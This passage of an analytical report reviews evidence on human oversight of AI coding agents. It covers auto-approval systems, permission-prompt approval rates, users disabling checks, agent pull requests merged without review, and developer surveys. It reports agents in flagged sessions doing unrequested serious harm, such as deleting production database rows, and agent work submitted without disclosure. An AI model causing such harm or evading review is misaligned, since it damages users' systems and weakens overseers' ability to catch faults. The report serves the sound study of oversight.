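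They also found that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, there were 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced. AI tools also write clearer pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to identify, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

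Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports much worse results for quality. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, used two years of data on 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, bugs per developer rose 54%, and median review time rose fivefold. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%.

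That comparison is weaker than the one He and colleagues made for output. AI use generally grew over those two years, so the quarters of highest use tended to come later, and anything else that changed over the period affects the result. Faros also reports only measures with a statistically significant correlation to AI use, so a flat revert rate like the one He and colleagues found would not have appeared in its report.

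The two sets of results can both be right. Incidents can rise while reverts stay flat if teams fix problems with new code instead of reverting the old change. The results may also differ because Faros covers many companies, while He and colleagues cover one. Faros's figures are a reason to count incidents before concluding that lighter review is harmless, but they don't show that lighter review caused the incidents.

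### Approval without a person

The company's pull requests took longer to complete as volume grew, then sped up again in early 2026. Counting from the first commit, He and colleagues found that the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were complete peaked at about 66 hours before falling. For pull requests with a commented human review, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes went through the slower human review queue, much as the queue calculation for the shop predicted.

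Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Merging one of these without a human review is not a bypass, because the company's rules allowed it. He and colleagues don't say how many of the pull requests merged without human review took this route and how many skipped a required human review.

AI-labelled pull requests that reached a person took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review. The labels weren't assigned at random, and AI-labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Still, the results give no sign that reviewers approved AI-labelled changes more readily than others. Automatic approval shortened the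 wait for many pull requests, so the true delay for those that still needed a person was probably longer.

Meta has gone further with automatic approval and published more about it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Meta employees, reports that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that approves and merges changes it classifies as low-risk and sends the rest to people.

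At Meta, an AI-written change normally has to pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude some code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes qualify, although some parts of Meta set their own limits. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it is safe. The change then waits for a set period and merges unless someone rejects it. Meta is stricter with code written by people. By default, only the safest 5% of those changes qualify.

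Meta also uses human rejections to help decide which changes can skip review. Its agent works from stored instructions, one set for each type of change, such as removing unused code. To qualify for RADAR, a set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. This is a sensible use of an override rate, but it works best at the start, because people have little chance to reject changes once they stop reviewing them. Meta then has to rely on reverts and incidents to notice that a type of change has become less safe.

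RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR is supposed to select changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these lower rates may partly reflect that selection rather than the quality of its reviews. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. An unflagged change would then be about a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one, even if the same person reviewed both.

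The better comparison would be between low-risk changes that a person reviewed and low-risk changes that nobody reviewed. Adams and colleagues didn't assign changes at random and don't claim a causal effect on safety. A brief footnote reports that experts examined every incident. Its wording is not entirely clear, but they seem to have thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That supports automatic approval for this kind of work, though a company's own experts, judging a fault afterwards, can more easily believe it was undetectable. Meta could test this by having people review a random 2% of qualifying changes and counting the faults they find.

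Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. The reported reduction of "over 330%" in the time to finish a change can't be correct, since a reduction cannot exceed 100%. It may mean that changes that people reviewed took more than four times as long to finish.

### Overruling an AI reviewer

At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, an AI reviewer can block a merge, and a human reviewer can force approval by commenting "break glass". According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), people did this 288 times in 30 days, on 0.6% of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). The company says it is proudest of this figure.

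Most merge requests probably had no block to overrule, so a low rate would be expected even if people often disagreed with the blocks. The reviewer leans towards approval, and a single warning doesn't stop a merge. Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of merge requests blocked. People overruled nearly 10% of the blocks if there were 3,000, or 48% if there were 600. Some uses of the command involve no disagreement, since Cloudflare also intends it for urgent fixes and outages at AI providers.

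The count leaves out milder ways of overruling the AI reviewer. A developer can close a finding by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If the developer replies "I disagree", the AI reads the explanation and may still respond with a counterargument. Developers in a hurry therefore have a reason to write "won't fix" without explaining why. Cloudflare could remove this incentive by accepting a short explanation without further argument, at least for findings below the critical level.

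### Prompts, plans and broad permissions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. Users may be paying less attention, but the agent may instead have become better at choosing commands, or the users who still saw prompts in August may have differed from those in March. Anthropic doesn't describe how it calculated either figure.

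It accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are approving by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, users who refuse every dangerous command will have a rejection rate only 0.2 percentage points higher than users who refuse none. Nearly all of the 3% of prompts that people reject could be for harmless commands they didn't want. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

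Users can also intervene without refusing a prompt. Digital Watch describes earlier Anthropic research in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. A developer who stops a running agent when it opens the wrong database has overruled it, but the approval rate doesn't include that decision.

Users' settings are a clearer sign that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or contact a server. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had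 written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one, and in the second, about 24% of all active users did.

At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers turning off the checks acceptable, but it doesn't report how many. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the automated approver.

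These choices distort the approval rate, much as Firefox's stored exceptions distorted its click-through rate. The 97% doesn't include actions taken for users who have turned prompts off. Users who set rules to allow safe commands answer only the remaining prompts, which are probably riskier than average.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan combined 16 separate decisions and users had a 3% chance of objecting to each, they would reject 39% of plans without examining any decision more closely. People who ask for a plan may also be doing harder work or may want to be consulted. And since "No, keep planning" is the normal way to request an improvement, some rejections are closer to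 edits than to refusals.

The contrast still gives a team a good reason to ask developers to approve plans. A plan arrives once, and the developer can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt to run a test command gives them much less to usefully disagree with. But plan approval can't replace checks on commands, because an agent with a sound plan can still run the migration against the wrong database. In the shop, the team could require a person to approve the plan and any write to live orders, and let software decide on most of the commands in between.

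Some users of auto mode review only certain actions themselves. In *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the comments that Claude Code writes on colleagues' pull requests before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so these examples don't show how common such habits are.

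One Gusto team found that about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included an auto mode denial. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the approver is useful without getting in the way. The 10% figure can't be compared with the 3% of prompts that people reject, because it counts sessions, and each session contains many actions. If the approver checked 50 actions in a typical session, denying one action in 500 would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions. The figure also doesn't show whether the denials were correct, although one engineer said those he had seen made sense.

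Fewer interruptions may create more work for code reviewers. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. If auto mode caused the increase, it also gave their colleagues more pull requests to review.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at level 7 or above on the ten-point severity scale meant damage on the order of deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level that the user had not explicitly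 requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison measures damage in real work. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. If the flagging rates were reversed, auto mode's advantage would be much larger than the published figures suggest.

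The grading is also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's scores. Users may not have approved every harmful action in a manual session. If the user had allowed every Python command, the agent could have deleted the rows without showing a prompt.

Users also chose their own mode. If many follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes production changes themselves, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake can destroy production data. Serious harm could then occur more often in those sessions even if the people approving each action were more careful than the software.

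## Rejected and unreviewed agent changes in public repositories

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their review records, but anyone can read the pull requests of an open-source project. Researchers have used these pull requests to study thousands of decisions about agents' work. They can see what people did on GitHub but usually have to infer their reasons.

### What a pull request records

Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a pull request is attributed to an agent based on the account that opened it, labels added by the agent's platform, or details in the commits. Studies of human decisions mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from popular repositories, because these come with comments, reviews and code changes.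 Codex accounts for 21,799 of them, so unweighted averages mostly reflect its results.

Researchers reconstruct a decision from the sequence of commits, reviews and comments and from how the pull request ended. Each review also has a state, which *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) lists as commented, approved, changes requested or dismissed. Researchers normally count a merged pull request as accepted and one closed without merging as rejected. The results also depend on whether they count pull requests that are still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes open pull requests and reports that projects merged 55% of Copilot's pull requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) includes them and reports 43%.

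Comparing agent pull requests with human ones takes extra work. AIDev has 6,618 pull requests labelled as human but doesn't include their comments, reviews or commits, so *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) had to collect these from GitHub. The labels are also unreliable. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) removed 1,044 of the "human" pull requests, almost one in six, because bots or AI agents had created them.

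These records leave out plans and commands that developers refused before opening a pull request, and anything people said in person or in a private chat. AIDev also lacks the repositories' branch protection settings. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) explains that researchers can't collect these settings afterwards on a large scale, because GitHub's API requires administrator access. Most of the data comes from the first seven months of 2025, and agents have improved considerably since then.

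### Rejection without a reason

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. They found no clear reason for the rejection in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so open-source projects often reject people's pull requests without a clear explanation too.

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 353 rejected agent pull requests. They attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or a newer change that replaced the old one. Only the remaining 33.1% had no observable rationale. Ehsani and colleagues classed 38% of 600 such pull requests as abandoned without meaningful human review. Another 38 were no longer accessible, and they assigned a reason to each of the rest.

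All three studies used AIDev, so the researchers' choices must explain much of the difference. The mix of agents seems to explain little of it, although Nakashima and colleagues sampled every agent equally and Peralta and colleagues sampled agents roughly in proportion to their rejections. The mix could matter because Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback for 82.6% of Codex's rejected pull requests but for only 49.5% of Devin's. But reweighting those results to match Peralta and colleagues' mix lowers the agents' share only from 69.0% to about 67%.

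Peralta and colleagues also limited their study to repositories with at least 500 stars, which users give to projects they like, while the other two studies required only 100. They report removing 1,249 pull requests that had no human comments, which should have excluded many silent closures. Some must have remained, because the researchers describe many of their unexplained cases as closed without comments.

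The coding rules probably matter at least as much. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the discussion, whereas Peralta and colleagues also accepted a failing test as evidence. Suppose the shop's migration fails a test, a colleague mentions the Swiss orders over lunch, and the developer closes the pull request without writing anything. Nakashima and colleagues would record no feedback, and Peralta and colleagues would record an agent failure. Ehsani and colleagues could classify it as either an abandoned pull request or a failed test, and none of the three groups would learn about the Swiss orders.

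Ehsani and colleagues had no category for an unknown reason, so their coders had to choose a specific reason even when the evidence was weak. The two coders' agreement was 0.55 on the first 50 pull requests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they refined the categories, it rose to 0.91 across the first 100. The coders came to apply the categories consistently, but they could still have agreed on the wrong reason.

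Two narrower studies found shares in between. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined bug fixes and excluded Codex. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined security changes, for which reviewers may be more inclined to give a reason.

| Study | Rejected pull requests | Selection | Main evidence for a reason | Share without a reason |
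|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654 | Equal numbers from each agent and from people | Discussion | 67.9% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | At least 500 stars; some without human comments removed | Discussion, test results, workflow events | 33.1% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | Spread across five agents | Discussion, test results | No such category; 38% abandoned or not reviewed |
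| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | Bug fixes, excluding Codex | Discussion, test results | 49.3% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 | Security-related changes | Maintainers' comments | 38.8% |

### Why closures are a poor measure of dissent

Many pull requests are closed without any disagreement. Devin can withdraw its own inactive pull requests, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of the rejections of its pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. Some pull requests were never meant to be merged, including one whose author only wanted to see how Copilot would handle the task. Ehsani and colleagues found that 23% duplicated work in another pull request. Abujadallah and colleagues found that in 7.5% of the rejected bug fixes, the agent had failed, for example by becoming unreachable.

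Explicit distrust of AI code was rare. It was the recorded reason for one of the 545 rejected agent pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues' sample, and for about four of the 219 in Rabbi and colleagues'. These are minimums, since people who closed pull requests without giving a reason might have had the same objection. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reviewers could add a brief tag such as "risk" or "test" when they close a pull request.

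Projects also merge some agent pull requests after a reviewer has dissented, and a study that counted only closures would miss these cases. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found 28 in which the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback and another 28 in which a reviewer added commits to the agent's work. Together these make up 15.4% of the sample. If the sample is representative, projects merged about 950 of the full set of 9,799 pull requests after one of these interventions and rejected about 1,290 because of a clear agent failure.

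In the shop, a colleague could persuade the developer to replace "EUR" with the currency of the customer's country before merging. The colleague would have corrected the agent's mistake, but a measure based on closures would count the merged change as agreement with the agent.

### Merged without a recorded review

Duma and colleagues found no review of any kind on 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests. Most of the others had only AI review, leaving about 16% with any human review. These figures include pull requests that were never merged.

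In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's received some human review. The low overall share for agents therefore mostly reflects which repositories they worked in. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in these repositories were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% of their comments on people's pull requests. A person could write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" with or without reading the change carefully.

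In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied merged changes that touched both an application and the infrastructure that builds or runs it. They paired each with an application-only change by the same agent. The changes in each pair touched a similar number of application files and matched in programming-language family, area of the code and whether they included tests. A merge counted as silent if nobody except the author and bots had commented on or reviewed it.

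| Author and dataset | Silent merges, application only | Silent merges, application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agents' mixed changes were often merged without recorded human inspection, in 43.1% of cases in one dataset and 56.2% in the other. But the results don't show that touching infrastructure makes people less likely to inspect a change. When changes touched infrastructure, merges without recorded inspection were less common in AIDev and more common in MOSAIC-3M, where the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

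The gap between agents and people is more consistent. Among authors with no formal role in the project, 82.7% of people's merged changes received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents'. Soualhi and Suleiman report this as a 63.7% reduction in the odds of review. The odds are the number of reviewed changes divided by the number of unreviewed ones, so a drop of 19 percentage points takes them from about 4.8 to 1.7. The calculation adjusts for the size of the change and the popularity of the repository, but it doesn't compare changes within the same repository. An agent that uses its own account may also appear to have no formal role even when a maintainer gave it the task.

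Missing reviews matter more for these changes than for most because over 70% of agents' mixed changes altered the automated build-and-test or deployment process. If the shop's agent edits both the migration and the test job that checks it, a passing result gives little assurance that either is correct.

### Who pressed the merge button

Chung and Hassan examined 29,585 completed pull requests and treated the account that performed the merge as the approver. They found approvers classified as agents on only 54 of the merged pull requests, or 0.24%. A person had already reviewed 33 of those 54, so in those cases a bot only carried out the merge after a person had accepted the change.

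The other 21 had no recorded review. A maintainer might have set GitHub to merge them automatically once the tests passed, or an administrator might have waived the usual rules. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on merges that software made without a human decision. Their classification also counts an account as an agent if its name contains "bot", so a person called Talbot could be among the 54. Such errors affected 0.36% of the events they could check, a small share but larger than 0.24%. The data also predates GitHub's September 2026 option to let Copilot's approval count towards a merge requirement, so today's number could be quite different.

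These results are compatible with the high rates of silent merging. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex's pull requests were merged directly after initial development without a recorded review, and someone can merge code without reading it.

But a developer may have read the code carefully without leaving a record. Someone who works alone could study Codex's changes for an hour, open a pull request and merge it two minutes later. As its author, the developer couldn't record an approval, and Soualhi and Suleiman would ignore the author's own comments. Two colleagues could also go through the change on a call. The median silent merge of a mixed change came about half an hour after the pull request was opened, but this doesn't include any reading beforehand.

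A recorded review is also ambiguous, because neither Chung and Hassan's data nor a company's records show whether an approval was thorough or took 30 seconds. A missing record is better evidence that nobody independently approved the change than that nobody read it.

### Disclosed and undisclosed agents

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compares 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that configure servers, networks and access rights. The study classed agent work as disclosed if an agent's account had opened the pull request or the description carried an agent's signature, and as undisclosed if the only sign was in the commits, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Reviewers could still find that sign, so undisclosed work was not necessarily concealed on purpose.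 Work with no trace of an agent was classed as human, though it may include some AI-written code.

Barrak and colleagues also counted conventional bots separately, which mostly make routine updates. Projects merged 51.8% of the bots' pull requests. Counting those pull requests as human would have lowered the human merge rate from 78.9% to about 69% and made agents look much better by comparison.

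| | Human | Undisclosed agent | Disclosed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |
| Difference from human, in points | – | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| After adjusting for size, tool and month | – | +6.2 | −4.2 |
| Also comparing within the same repository | – | −4.0 | −10.4 |

Projects merged a larger share of undisclosed agents' changes than of people's overall, but a smaller share within the same repository. This can happen if agents work mainly in repositories that merge most changes. Suppose one repository merges 90% of people's changes and 86% of agents', while a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If agents send nine-tenths of their changes to the first and people divide theirs equally, the overall rates are 83% for agents and 75% for people. The real repositories differed in a similar way. Those with undisclosed agent work merged 86.2% of people's changes, and the others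 merged 75.6%.

The gap may be larger for disclosed agents because people scrutinise work more closely when they know an agent wrote it, or because these agents submit different work. New infrastructure was created in 34.0% of disclosed agents' changes, compared with 21.4% of people's. But adjusting for the type of change did not alter the agents' 8.4-point gap in a screened sample.

A more promising explanation is that developers have often filtered the undisclosed work before submitting it. Someone who runs an agent locally can discard three bad attempts and submit the fourth, while an agent that opens its own pull requests makes its failures public. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer had submitted it, but 70.3% when the agent had opened the pull request. For Claude, they merged 88.3% of disclosed work and 89.8% of undisclosed work. In Chung and Hassan's data, people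 started at least 95.6% of Claude Code's pull requests, including ones that named the agent, which may explain why Claude's two rates are so close. These merge rates don't adjust for the repository, so they support the filtering explanation without proving it.

There is less evidence that agents' changes face harsher scrutiny. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent pull requests from types of work with lower merge rates. Only four closures explicitly concerned the use of AI, which had been disclosed in all four cases, but 27 had no available reason. Soualhi and Suleiman found that agents' changes were reviewed less often, which also suggests no extra scrutiny, but their finding covers only merged changes and would miss any that reviewers inspected and refused. An AI label also made no clear difference in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

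Wasteful configurations don't seem to explain why agents' changes were merged less often than people's. In 2,645 matched pairs of changes to Amazon cloud infrastructure, 10.4% of agents' changes and 10.3% of people's introduced at least one of six wasteful or hard-to-maintain patterns. The comparison doesn't cover security or whether the code worked, so reviewers may still have had good reasons to reject more of the agents' changes.

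## What developers say in interviews and surveys

A company's records may show that a reviewer approved a change within two minutes, but not that the change's author had asked for approval three times that morning. To learn that, researchers have to ask reviewers and rely on what those reviewers remember and are willing to say.

### Review pressure at one large company

The largest study of this kind is by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then ran a survey there from 29 July to 21 August 2026. The researchers don't name the company, but they call it their own, and three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Most of the interviewees were among the heaviest reviewers in two large repositories. The researchers emailed the survey to 28,130 people from a random sample of recent commenters on the company's code-hosting platform,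 and 2,590 gave usable answers.

Different people saw different questions and could skip many of them, so no item in this table has 2,590 answers. The frequencies come from 638 to 905 people per item. The comparisons come from 242 to 317, all of whom had professional experience from before AI-assisted coding.

| Reported experience | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI | Overall change |
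|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | Increase |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | Increase |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | Unclear |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | Increase |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% | Decrease |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | Increase |
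| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across changes | 23% | 24% | 32% | Decrease |
| I had to repeat feedback from other changes | 18% | 23% | 21% | Unclear |
| A change merged without the review I wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% | Unclear |
| The author's revisions did not address my comments | 14% | 24% | 31% | Decrease |

Almost half of respondents say that authors now more often fail to explain their changes, but only 24% run into this at least half the time. One interviewee described asking an author why the code worked as it did and being told that the AI had written it that way and the author had left it.

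Of 322 respondents, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% did not. 53% had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. According to 44%, many objections also come later than they used to because authors discuss design with reviewers less in advance; 20% disagreed. The paper's text gives 56% and 15% for this last item, but those figures belong to a different row of its table.

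Some interviewees said that changes were merging before they could review them, but the survey found no clear increase in how often this happened. This result is compatible with the fall in review coverage that He and colleagues measured at another company, since a change can merge unreviewed without anyone having wanted to review it. Reviewers may also fail to notice some of the changes they would have wanted to review. One interviewee usually noticed them only afterward.

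The survey did not support several other complaints from the interviews. Respondents reported no clear change in unconventional code, in problems the author should have caught, or in friction over how strict a review should be. They felt that authors disrespected their time less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that their interviewees, who were senior and had heavy review loads, saw the worst of these problems. The comparison groups were also small, so an unclear result doesn't show that nothing changed.

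Only 9% of the people who received the email gave usable answers, and 6% finished the survey. With 638 to 905 answers, random sampling error is about three or four percentage points, but differences between respondents and nonrespondents could cause a much larger error. If 41% of respondents often felt pressure to review faster but only 20% of nonrespondents did, the figure for everyone invited would be about 22%. The survey could also understate the pressure, since the most overloaded reviewers may not have had time for a 15-minute survey.

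Broader surveys suggest that these problems aren't limited to one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, a responsive author, and someone to maintain the code after it merged. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies before AI reviewers became as common as they are now. Those developers expected to spend at least as much effort on review over the next five years as they had before.

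### Does AI review relieve the pressure?

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of the 2,590 respondents had used AI to review code. None of the four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try AI. One interviewee said he had written his review agent because reviews could otherwise have filled his whole day.

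The same people might have fallen even further behind without AI review, so this doesn't show that it is useless. Of the respondents, 78% said it had a positive effect on the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had a negative one, while 68% said it made them faster and 11% said slower. People can review faster and still fall behind if the growth in the number of changes outweighs the time saved on each. If AI cut a review from 30 minutes to 20 while the number of reviews doubled, total review time would still rise by a third.

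There is more reason to doubt the opinions about quality. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment found no more of the serious faults with an AI review than without one, though the experiment used a much older model. In Newman and colleagues' survey, between 963 and 1,214 people answered each question about problems with AI review, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers offered helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for this worry.

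### What reviewers found helpful

The survey also asked which measures, apart from using AI for review, had helped most. Respondents could name two that they had used or seen in use. The first column below is based on 646 people and the second on 635.

| Measure | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| More context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
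| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Review training or dedicated knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

Most of the top measures move work to the author of the code change. One engineering manager interviewed has his team run a review agent before opening a pull request, then asks the AI the same question himself to see whether they did. In the shop, the developer would have to read the migration and state which countries it affects before asking a colleague to review it. That would remove some careless mistakes, though probably not the one about Switzerland. Newman and colleagues accept that a check by the author may not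 free reviewers to concentrate on larger questions, because authors and reviewers see a change differently.

They also conclude that organisational support is among the most helpful measures, but they count documentation as support. Management encouragement ranked fourth, and only 11% of respondents put extra people or hours in their top two.

People could vote only for measures they had seen, so the ranking partly reflects how common each measure is. About four-fifths of the people who had seen training put it in their top two, compared with two-thirds of those who had seen self-review. But counting only people who had seen a measure can also mislead, because someone who had seen only two could name both without finding either very useful. Newman and colleagues ranked a separate list of ways to ration attention, using a statistical model that accounts for these limited choices. Being selective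 within a change tied for first with allowing more time, but the margins of error overlapped across the whole list, so the order is far from certain.

Even a precise ranking would only show which measures people preferred. Everyone in the sample had recently commented on code, and reviewers have a reason to like self-review, since it gives authors more of the work. To find out whether self-review stops more bad changes, a company would have to introduce it in some teams before others and compare their catch rates.

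### Four kinds of oversight and four shortcuts

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. They found four kinds of supervision, two of which happen before the agent writes any code.

Some developers set limits in advance by keeping a file of standing instructions for the agent or listing things it must never delete, while others left the default settings alone. Developers also drafted plans with the agent and divided tasks into small pieces, putting effort into this to avoid repairs later. Some wrote the most important lines of code themselves when the agent repeatedly failed to do what they wanted.

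Live monitoring, the third kind, was rare. Most developers never followed the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually just glanced at it. Correcting an agent partway through didn't work well. One developer couldn't get it back on track with new instructions, so he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Overruling a running agent therefore takes more work than the single keypress needed to stop it, which gives developers a reason to let it finish.

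That leaves later review, where developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, function names or the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer argued that people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the tests. This resembles StrongDM's policy and has the same weakness, because nobody may think to test a Swiss customer. Another developer gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, but without the customer's country, both could easily answer "EUR".

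The fourth shortcut also shows the limits of careful reading. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted that he was no judge of Go.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and developers did adjust their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that other systems depended on, and another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. But the evidence is limited. The participants were keen users in well-funded companies who gave their agents fairly small tasks, so live monitoring mattered less than it would in today's longer runs. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and Newman and colleagues probably did their study there too. The two studies may therefore partly describe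 one company's habits.

### Rules, tests and people

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), a smaller Swiss study, describes teams that rely less on the final review. It combines interviews with five practitioners and a late-2025 survey of 50 computer science alumni. The paper describes three layers of supervision. Specifications and standing instructions guide the agent before it writes code. Automatic checks then reject code that breaks a stated rule, and people judge what the rules can't express, such as whether a design will still make sense in two years.

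One interviewee estimated that his team spent two-thirds of its time refining specifications, and that reviewing a large AI-written change took three or four times as long as generating it. Unlike most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues met, he preferred to watch the agent step by step and interrupt early. Another interviewee said that review fell behind on one project, and AI-written changes accumulated for months until the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

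The layers could also make it less clear who is responsible for what. When asked how collaboration had changed, 8 of the 50 survey respondents said that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. The respondents were a convenience sample, and the finding did not come from any of the five interviews. It is consistent with another survey result, in which 23 of the 50 said that their organisation governed AI use only informally or didn't monitor it at all.

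### A theory from 3,100 texts

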